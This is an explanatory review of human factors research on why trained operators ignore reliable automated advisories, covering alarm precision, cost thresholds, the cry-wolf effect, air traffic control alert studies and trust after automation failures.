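# Operator training that leads to distrust and disuse of reliable automation

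## What disuse is and when ignoring an advisory is a mistake

Disuse of automation means ignoring or rejecting an automated tool when using it would give a better expected result. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its opposite, misuse, means depending on a tool when checking it or doing without it would give a better expected result. Both matter most where a few people supervise a large and dangerous system through instruments, as in the control rooms of power grids, process plants and air traffic centres. Operators there learn part of their work on simulators, and their courses often show automated tools failing to teach them that the tools are not infallible. Such a course may make operators so suspicious that they ignore advice they should follow. Few experiments test this whole process, from training to behaviour in the control room. Most test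 only one step, often with students or on tasks very different from control-room work.

Suppose an operator on a regional transmission grid has just finished a week's course on a new decision-support tool. In the simulator, the tool warned of overloads that did not exist, missed a real one, and wrongly attributed a voltage drop to a healthy transformer. Now, on a real shift, the tool warns that a high-voltage line will exceed its thermal limit within twenty minutes. It recommends a redispatch, in which one power station lowers its output and a more expensive one elsewhere raises its output to reduce the current through the line. The line's meters look normal. The operator remembers the tool's errors in the simulator and does not adjust the generators.

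The case is invented, but engineers are building similar software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which finds and corrects violations of voltage, thermal and connectivity limits, and DrAgent, which shows its fault analysis step by step so that operators can inspect the reasoning.

Whether the operator made a mistake depends on how likely the warning was to be true, given what the operator could know, and on how serious the consequences of each possible error would have been. Whether the line later overloads does not settle the question. A driver who arrives safely without a seat belt has not shown that the belt was useless, and an operator who ignores a warning that turns out to be false may still have chosen badly.

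### Advisories, trust and calibration

An advisory is an alert, diagnosis or recommended action that an automated tool gives to a human operator, who decides what to do. The simulator course in the example contained a false alarm (an alert when nothing is wrong), a miss (no alert when something is wrong) and a misdiagnosis (a real problem that the tool detects but explains wrongly). The training failure rate is the share of the tool's outputs that contain such errors in the scenarios a trainee sees. Field reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct in real service. Instructors choose scenarios for what they teach, so the training failure rate need not be related to field reliability.

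Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, experience and hearsay form beliefs about the tool, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. A course full of automation failures could affect any of these steps, so a drop in trust on a questionnaire does not yet amount to disuse.

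Calibration is agreement between how reliable an operator thinks a tool is and how reliable it actually is. Lee and See apply the term to trust rather than belief, and call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They add a requirement that is important for training, functional specificity, which is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the separate functions of one tool. If the grid tool's diagnoses are poor but its overload warnings are excellent, an operator whose trust has low functional specificity may see the diagnoses fail and start to doubt the warnings too.

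People seem inclined to underestimate imperfect tools even without training that discourages trust in them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments with this result and mentions one proposed explanation, that people expect machines to be flawless and so give their errors too much weight. In one of these experiments, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse job that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants who were told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave the most accurate estimates. A warehouse simulation differs from a control room, but the result suggests that stating the true failure rate may not be enough for operators to judge reliability accurately.

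### Use, misuse, disuse

The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on its operators.

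Lee and See give real examples of the two operator errors, misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused an automated navigation system by failing to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their potential benefit. Disuse rarely makes the news in the same way because it usually results in a missed benefit.

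However, the 1997 definition gives no standard for what counts as "too little" use. An operator who rejects nine out of ten warnings from a tool may be wasting a good tool or sensibly ignoring a bad one. The stricter definition at the start of this section therefore compares the expected results of using the tool and not using it, case by case.

It also helps to separate two behaviours that the word "use" runs together. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance, and Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, restate the distinction. Compliance is acting when the tool gives an alert. Reliance is refraining from action or checks when the tool is silent. The grid operator who ignores the overload warning fails to comply; a colleague who recalculates every line flow by hand through a quiet night, in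 case the tool has missed something, does not rely. (Much recent writing on AI uses "reliance" for any acceptance of a machine's advice. Here the word keeps Meyer's narrow sense.)

Both terms describe behaviour that an observer can record without guessing the operator's state of mind. This makes them useful, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the operator is right to act that way. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, an unsuitable amount of compliance or reliance can be a sign of either disuse or misuse. The colleague's hand calculations waste a night if the tool almost never misses an overload, but they are a sound precaution if it misses one a week.

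### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, given everything the operator knows at that moment. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, which in the grid case is the cost of running a more expensive power station unnecessarily. Let L be the loss from ignoring a true alarm, minus what acting on it would have cost.

An operator who acts pays C only if the alarm is false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C. An operator who ignores the alarm pays L only if it is true, so the expected cost of ignoring is pL. Acting is better when

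(1 − p)C < pL, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a needless redispatch costs $20,000, and an ignored overload trips the line and cuts power to a town, at a cost of $980,000. The operator should then act on any warning whose chance of being true exceeds the threshold of 20,000/1,000,000, or 2%. Even if 97 out of 100 overload warnings were false, the operator should still respond to every one, though most people who have worked with such a tool would find that hard to accept.

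Besides acting on an alarm or ignoring it, operators can usually check it by telephoning a substation, running a separate power-flow calculation or looking at a second sensor. Suppose for the moment that a check costs k and always gives the right answer in time. The operator then pays k whether or not the alarm is true, and checking is the best of the three responses when k is below both (1 − p)C and pL. If a check costs $1,000 in the example, it is the best response when the alarm is between about 0.1% and 95% likely to be true. A course that teaches operators to check warnings therefore does not teach them disuse, as long as the checks are cheap and quick.

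### Why an accurate tool can give mostly false alarms

The p in these formulas starts from alarm precision, the probability that an alarm is true. Precision is easy to confuse with accuracy, but the two can differ greatly.

Suppose the grid tool examines a line every few minutes and a real overload is developing in 1 case out of 200. The tool raises an alarm in 95% of the cases with a real overload (its hit rate) and in 2% of the cases without one (its false-alarm rate). Out of 20,000 cases, 100 have an overload, and the tool catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises 398 false alarms in the other 19,900 cases. The operator therefore sees 493 alarms, of which 95 are true, so the tool's precision is 95/493, or about 19%.

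That is Bayes' rule in whole numbers. In symbols, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b (the share of cases with a real problem), precision is hb/(hb + f(1 − b)). The false alarms win because they have so many more occasions to occur: 2% of a very large number is more than 95% of a small one. Parasuraman, with Hancock and Olofinboba, made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that are not coming, because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to this source. Designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, and operators then stop heeding alarms that are so often false. (When that experience makes responses to true alarms slower or rarer, the result is the cry-wolf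 effect.)

The same invented tool gives a correct output in 19,597 of the 20,000 cases, counting its correct silences, so its field reliability is 98%. When it is silent, it is wrong about once in 3,900 cases, so reliance on its silence is very well founded. But about four in five of its alarms are false, so compliance with them usually feels foolish. An engineer reading the specification and an operator listening to the alarms could therefore form very different opinions of the tool, and the figures would support both.

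It is still the right response. At 19% the alarm is far above the 2% threshold, and the expected costs per alarm are not close:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is true | Cost if it is false | Expected cost at 19% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | $980,000 | $0 | about $189,000 |
| Act at once | $0 | $20,000 | about $16,000 |
| Check, then decide | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

So the operator who left the generators alone and did nothing else committed disuse, even though the warning was probably false. At these costs, and with the tool's hit and false-alarm rates unchanged, ignoring the warning would be correct only if real overloads were rarer than about 1 in 2,300, instead of 1 in 200.

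An operator who weighs costs perfectly would be justified in ignoring the warning only if training lowered their estimate of the tool's precision from 19% to below 2%. A course in which half the alarms were false would not lower it nearly that far, even if the trainee took the course's failure rate as the tool's real one. If operators do ignore such warnings after failure-heavy training, then either the course has pushed their estimate below 2% or they are not weighing costs this way.

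If L is $100,000, the threshold rises to about 17%, and an operator who thinks precision is 15% when it is actually 19% will now ignore warnings that deserve action. That mistake costs about $3,000 per alarm, compared with about $173,000 in the original example. Small calibration errors therefore cause wrong refusals mainly where those refusals cost little. Expensive wrong refusals require a large calibration error or a different cause.

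### Refusals that are not disuse

Ignoring an advisory is sometimes correct. If an ignored overload would cost only $60,000, because automatic protection would cut the line off safely and few customers would notice, the threshold for acting is 25%. An operator who can only act or ignore should then ignore an alarm that is 19% likely to be true, even though the tool itself has not changed.

Scepticism can also rest on evidence about the particular case. Precision is the value of p before the operator looks at anything else, and the meters in the example looked normal. Suppose meters look normal in 90% of false alarms but also in 20% of true ones, since the tool forecasts an overload that has not happened yet. The odds that the alarm is true then fall from 95:398 to about a fifth of that, and p drops from 19% to about 5%. The normal reading is a reason to doubt the warning, but it does not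 justify ignoring it, because 5% is still above the 2% threshold. Pushing p below the threshold would take a reading about twelve times likelier in a false alarm than in a true one. Some readings are that informative, and an operator who rejects a warning because of one is using the tool correctly.

Checking can do harm when it delays action. If there is one chance in ten that a real overload trips the line before the check is finished, the delay adds about $19,000 to the expected cost of checking, which makes acting at once cheaper. At one chance in twenty, checking is still cheaper. An operator who has learned to verify everything may therefore perform well during ordinary shifts but respond badly in an emergency that leaves no time to check.

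Responsibility is a harder case. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that power grids count as critical infrastructure, so AI tools for their operators must comply with the European Union's AI Act and have human oversight. Oversight means little if the human may never refuse. An operator who will have to answer for a redispatch may decline to order one that nobody can explain, even while thinking the tool is probably right. The formula can cover this case, but only once it is clear whose C and L to use. If a company reprimands operators for needless redispatches but never for ignoring warnings they judged false in good faith, an operator's personal C is large and personal L is small. Ignoring the alarm is then sensible for the operator but is disuse from the standpoint of the grid, and retraining operators about the tool's reliability will not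 change that.

Wiczorek and Meyer found something similar in the laboratory. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University sorted faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an automated detector. Half the products were faulty, and students lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so it made sense to follow an alarm if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Half the students had a detector that was more accurate than they were, with alarms that were right 90% of the time. Every student had 80 practice trials with the detector, with feedback after each one. The students with the better detector still underused it, though less so when feedback continued through the main trials. Those with the worse detector, which was less accurate than they were alone, followed it too much.

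Self-confidence had no effect on how far the students followed the detector, so the data did not support the obvious explanation that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves and go with the larger. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that the students treated the detector as a teammate and divided the work badly because nobody had told them who was responsible for what. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. But the experiment does show disuse among students who had practiced with the detector at its true error rate, so failure-heavy training was not the cause.

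Workload can also keep operators from using a tool, which can look like distrust. Lee and See observe that operators may trust a tool and intend to use it but still not do so, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If answering the overload warning means abandoning a worse fault on another line, the harm from neglecting that fault also counts, and ignoring the warning may be the best choice.

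Operators' trust in a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an aid's advice in 74.6% of the trials where it was right and 68% of those where it was wrong. The correlation between their trust and their compliance was 0.45, so trust explained only about 20% of the variation in compliance. A training study that measures only trust therefore cannot show whether operators disused the tool.

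### How often people reject correct advice

Recent experiments on AI advice give some idea of how often people wrongly reject it. None of them concerns control-room operators or training with failures, so they bear only on whether people reject advice that they would do better to take. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sets out the usual labels in this literature, which are "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice and "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice. These labels depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, whereas disuse and misuse depend on whether following it was the better bet beforehand. A person can therefore have good reason to reject advice that turns out to be correct.

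The totals can still reveal disuse if the refusals as a group did worse than acceptance would have. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people from outside the car trade to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Participants had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds and received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides were errors. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, whereas accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

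Participants often rejected correct AI advice (disuse) and also often accepted wrong advice (misuse). Which error looks worse depends on the denominator. They rejected correct advice in 21% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15%, which could suggest that people are too suspicious of AI. But wrong advice was much rarer than correct advice. Participants accepted 61% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the correct advice, which could suggest that they are too trusting.

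In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements and found a stronger tendency to reject AI advice. The tasks ranged from spotting deepfakes to diagnosing skin cancer, and some participants were dermatologists or colonoscopy specialists. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

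Those two percentages are hard to read as healthy caution, because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. On Berger and colleagues' figures, people would have been right equally often if they had always switched to the AI's answer, but they switched only some of the time and were right in about 52% of the disputed cases. If the stakes are equal on both sides, that is disuse. In medicine they seldom are, and a doctor who would much rather order a needless biopsy than miss a cancer should accept the AI's answer more readily when it indicates cancer than when it rules cancer out. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to people's difficulty in telling correct advice from wrong advice and partly to a general reluctance to take advice.

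By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found little disuse in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI partners. The teams gave their own answer, saw the AI answers and then settled on a final one. They passed up correct AI help in only 3.9% of opportunities and let a wrong AI answer replace their own correct one in 1.7%. These players were experts at trivia and were playing to win, and they did far better than the amateur car appraisers.

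But in about half of the cases the players had no answer of their own, or none they felt sure of, and then they took an AI answer 96% of the time, which is easy to do without an alternative. When a team had a wrong answer and one of its AI partners agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the other partner's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The grid operator with normal-looking meters is closer to that second situation, with a rival view and an instrument that seems to confirm it. It is unknown how well findings about trivia players apply to grid operators, and the rest of the literature offers little help, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

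## Repeated false alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the cry-wolf effect in the 1980s and wrote *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* about it. Most experiments since then have studied false alarms that occur during the task, rather than ones an instructor showed people beforehand. These experiments are still relevant to training, because a simulator course full of false alarms could start the cry-wolf effect before an operator's first real shift.

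False alarms lower the operator's estimate of the tool's precision, and the lower estimate then delays or prevents a response to a true alarm. Either step may not happen. Operators may attribute the false alarms to a faulty sensor that engineers have since replaced, and so keep their high estimate. Or they may believe that nine alarms in ten are false but still answer every one, because a true alarm could signal a disaster.

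### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the cry-wolf effect has to show that operators answer true alarms more slowly or less often, not just that they ignore many alarms. Suppose an air traffic controller can perfectly tell true alerts from false ones, and answers only the true ones. Without making any mistakes, this controller would leave 28% of alerts unanswered in a control centre where 28% are false, and 58% in a centre where 58% are false.

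Counting unanswered alarms is a fair test only when people have no information besides the alarm. They then cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so someone who answers 40% of all alarms will, on average, answer 40% of the true ones.

Delayed responses to alerts are ambiguous too, because a delay does harm only if the lost time mattered. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a joystick task that stood in for flying while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. They expected pilots to respond later when more alerts were false, but thought they might also judge conflicts better, since the paths of two aircraft become easier to predict as time passes. When the ratio of false alerts to missed conflicts rose from 1:1 to 4:1, pilots did comply less, but their accuracy and joystick performance improved.

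### Laboratory experiments

Students tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. For *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), James Bliss had 138 students at the University of Central Florida respond to alarms while they worked on another task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the probability of a true alarm, which is known as probability matching, and about 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same pattern in a 1995 journal article.

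Probability matching is a poor compromise between ignoring every alarm and answering them all. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, nothing else distinguishes true alarms from false ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who matches, answering a random quarter of the alarms, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75) and still misses three-quarters of the true ones. If a missed alarm is far worse than a needless response, as in the grid example, the best policy is to answer every alarm, and matching again does badly.

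Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product while the students also did arithmetic to order chemicals. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters kept those rates fixed and varied only how common faulty containers were, from 5% to 81%, which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%.

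Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback, estimated how often the system erred, and then saw the true figures. The estimates were close to those figures, deviating slightly only at the extremes. This supports the first step of the cry-wolf process, because a hundred trials with feedback taught people roughly how far to believe an alarm. Trainees on a simulator course might learn the simulator's failure rate just as efficiently, whether or not that rate is realistic.

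In the first experiment the students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, students for whom 10% of alarms were true answered about 16% of their alarms, while those for whom at least 70% were true answered nearly all. Of the 35 students for whom half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly every one. Because the students could not tell true alarms from false, those who ignored alarms must have ignored many true ones, which is a real cry-wolf effect.

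But most of it was not disuse. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so acting on an alarm made sense only if it was more likely to be true than false. Students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time therefore did best by ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring alarms can be rational in such a setting, though not from a safety standpoint. In the grid example, where ignoring a true warning costs about fifty times as much as a needless redispatch, the same behaviour would be disuse. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would still ignore alarms with so much at stake.

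The other three experiments let students check whether an alarm was true. In the second, a check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals, and it always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Checking was the most common response at every precision up to 70%, and of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored most of them in the second half. Students with the least precise alarms made the best decisions about them because they checked nearly every one. At 10% precision, 98% of decisions were right, compared with 87% at 90% precision.

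All this checking reduced the number of orders students filled. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less filled about 61 orders per round, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. By a rough calculation from the scoring rules, the lost orders were worth about 21 points. At 10% precision, checking earned only about 13 points more than ignoring every alarm. These students were more careful than the points justified, which is the reverse of what the cry-wolf effect predicts.

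The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, with little effect. The fourth added a second side task, in which students opened and closed valves in a set order, and this brought the cry-wolf effect back at the lowest precision.

| Experiment | Students | Could they check? | Side tasks | Main response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | No | One | Ignored them |
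| Second | 80 | Yes | One | Checked them |
| Third | 60 | Yes, but slowly | One | Checked them |
| Fourth | 60 | Yes | Two | Ignored them |

Even in the fourth experiment, students whose alarms were true 30% of the time mostly kept checking. However, their checks were never wrong, and responding to an alarm took only a couple of clicks. In a control room, checks may sometimes be wrong and responding may take more work.

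### False alarms compared with misses

Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the other way round, so it matters which error does more harm. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) divided 32 students into four groups. All of them tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two each had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 gauge failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

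Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings. On a standard index of sensitivity, where higher is better, they scored 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for those with no aid. They also tracked the target less well than the group with the perfect aid, even when their aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, because students who no longer believe the alarm start watching the gauge all the time.

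Yet these students agreed with 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% among students whose aid never erred. Their scores suffered mainly because they also agreed with 35% of false alarms, which is closer to misuse than to disuse. Being able to read the gauge themselves, though with difficulty, probably protected them from the cry-wolf effect. So a finding that false alarms hurt performance does not by itself show that people have stopped responding to true ones.

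The effect of false alarms on reliance is less settled. In the chemical-plant experiments, students' reliance on a silent system depended on how often its silence was correct, and the number of false alarms made no obvious difference. Manzey and colleagues caution that they did not design their experiments to test this.

### Air traffic controllers at work

The best evidence from professionals comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may soon come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 495 of these conflict alerts at US en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

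Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as would happen even if every controller could perfectly tell true alerts from false ones. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true, and controllers at those centres were no slower to respond. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), counted any change in an aircraft's trajectory as a response. It also found no link between a centre's false-alert rate and how often aircraft lost their required separation.

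The main explanation is that controllers often acted before the alert. They watch the same traffic on radar and can judge for themselves whether two paths will cross, so the alert frequently concerned a conflict they had already seen and dealt with. The alert therefore gave them less new information, and its past errors could do less damage. The exception was when a conflict was harder to visualise: controllers relied more on the alert to detect it but complied with the alert less, even though these are the cases in which they most need its help.

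The study also lacks data on low precision, since between 42% and 72% of the alerts at each centre were true. In a 1995 laboratory experiment that Manzey and colleagues summarise, Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true and clearly slowed down when only 25% were. The share of true alerts at the control centres may never have been low enough for the effect to begin. With only five centres to compare, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

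The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned an analysis after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities, using voice recordings and data from the alerting software. Controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres and 44% at facilities in and around airports. For low-altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a lapse such as letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers did respond to, they had responded before the alert.

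Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary or a nuisance, meaning that the software had applied its rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information. A nuisance alert is not always a false alarm, because the danger may have been real until the controller removed it. The estimate seems to count every alert that controllers left unanswered or had already acted on. Near airports, controllers left 44% unanswered and had already acted on two-thirds of the remaining 56%, which adds up to about 81%. A follow-up paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gave lower estimates, which equal the shares left unanswered.

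That way of counting cannot detect a cry-wolf effect, because it treats any unanswered alert as unnecessary, even one that needed a response. The absence of operational errors is better evidence, but only about 300 of the conflict alerts went unanswered, too few to rule out a harmful lapse in one case out of a hundred. Allendoerfer and colleagues reasonably warn that nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, so that they respond poorly to genuine ones, but their figures do not test this.

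Conflict alerts in West African airspace are a much more extreme case. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review 315 alerts from January to November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false (the paper prints 99.99%). In 229 cases the software had mistaken two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft, and in another 29 there was no aircraft at all.

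With only two true alerts, this study cannot show how controllers respond to true alerts, so it cannot test the cry-wolf effect either. It did survey 26 controllers about how they treat alarms that are almost never right. Of these, 73% reported analysing a false alert before acknowledging it, and 27% reported inhibiting the alarms because there were so many. Inhibiting an alarm also silences it for real conflicts, but no incident followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, accurate warnings that let them deal with conflicts earlier.

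### Two accidents

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed while approaching Guam International Airport. A ground-based system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit in the accident investigation, records that the system could not give warnings in almost all of the Guam airspace. The change was made intentionally, "for the purpose of eliminating numerous nuisance low altitude alerts". Settings prepared in March 1993 had confined the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

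The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reports the investigators' conclusion that, if the warning system had worked as first intended, it would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact and would probably have alerted the controller. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the approach, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* names the FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor.

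The control room received no warning, so nobody there ignored one. The nuisance alerts had influenced the people who configured the system, and their decision applied to every controller, including any who would have responded to a warning. Experiments on individual operators do not capture this way that false alarms can lead to missed danger, and operator training would not have prevented it.

A more recent and apparently clearer example is the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), controllers there often heard conflict alerts, including many for aircraft on diverging paths. Five separate alerts occurred in the last 18 minutes before the collision, and the one for these two aircraft began about 26 seconds before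 impact. Wilson (2026) listed desensitisation as a concern in a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

But the controller did not ignore the alert. Homendy (2026) reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that, less than two seconds after the alert was audible on the recording, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. Three seconds later the controller told them to pass behind it, though most of that instruction never reached them. The crew said they had the airliner in sight. The controller recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic, so the alert may not have prompted the question.

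Homendy attributes the controller's difficulties to a heavy workload, with 12 aircraft on frequency, and to an expectation that the helicopter would stay clear. Pilots at the airport routinely took responsibility for avoiding other aircraft by sight, and this had worked many times before. On this account, the controller trusted the helicopter crew too much, regardless of how earlier false alerts had affected trust in the alarm.

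### When the effect appears

People are most likely to ignore true alarms when they cannot check them. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2003 review by Bliss of his own experiments, in which at most 12% of participants adopted a policy of answering every alarm or none when they could consult other information, but up to 52% did when they could not. At least half of the alarms in these experiments were true, so the policy often meant answering all of them. It means ignoring all of them when few alarms are true.

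Operators also have to fit checks around other work. Bliss and Dunn found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect when many alarms were false. In the chemical-plant experiments, adding a second side task had much more influence than making the check longer, so the time a check takes does not by itself explain why people skip it.

Low precision is the remaining condition, but the level at which operators stop responding varies. Responses slowed at 25% precision in Getty's experiment, while busy students in the chemical plant still checked most alarms at 30% and gave up checking at 10%. These differences probably reflect the tasks and the stakes as well as the precision.

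This evidence suggests that the grid operator, whose tool gives alarms that are true 19% of the time, would respond to an alarm on a quiet night by phoning the substation. During a storm, with several lines in trouble at once, the operator is more likely to ignore it. But storms also make real overloads more common. If an overload were developing in 1 case out of 20 instead of 1 in 200, about 71% of the same tool's alarms would be true. An operator who still judged the tool by its record on quiet nights would therefore underestimate its alarms most during storms, when they are most reliable.

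## Why one memorable failure can outweigh many successes

The cry-wolf effect builds up over many false alarms, but a single failure can also change how people treat a tool. In an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 further trials over three days, rating their trust after each one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when a pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40.

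Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In their model, low trust carries over, so one bad trial affects several later ones. Lee's 1992 dissertation on the simulated plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes the same lingering effect. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

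### How much a failure should count

One failure can reasonably outweigh many successes, because people who expect a tool to work learn much more from a failure than from another success.

Suppose an operator's opinion of a tool is equivalent to a remembered record of a correct outputs and b wrong ones, so that the estimated reliability is r = a/(a + b). After one more failure and n more successes, the estimate becomes (a + n)/(a + b + n + 1). It is back where it started when

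n = a/b = r/(1 − r).

If an operator thinks a tool is 70% reliable, between two and three successes make up for one failure. At 90% it takes nine successes, and at 98%, the field reliability of the grid tool in the earlier example, it takes 49. A failure therefore weighs too much only if it takes more successes than this to make up for it.

Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation from an automated aid lowered people's trust by about 4 to 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while a correct one raised it by 1 to 2. The 75 adults in the study, whose average age was 23, looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

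When trials differed only in whether the aid was right, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success. The formula gives ratios of 2.3, 4 and 9 for the three groups, so a ratio of three does not indicate overreaction to failures. This comparison is rough because trust ratings are not estimates of reliability. After the last trial, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, somewhat below the percentage of trials on which the aid was right.

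### One wrong diagnosis at the start

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested how one early failure affects behaviour as well as trust. Their 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose its faults by hand, and had to pass a test on another day to take part. They then received an automated aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair if the student agreed.

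Students could check a diagnosis by clicking tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each appearing for ten seconds. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work. The experimenters told everyone the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half the students. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one, which made four groups of 22.

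The experimenters tracked trust in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. In the group that saw no early failure, trust rose at first, then fell slightly below its starting level after the final wrong diagnosis. Trust in the other group fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the first group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

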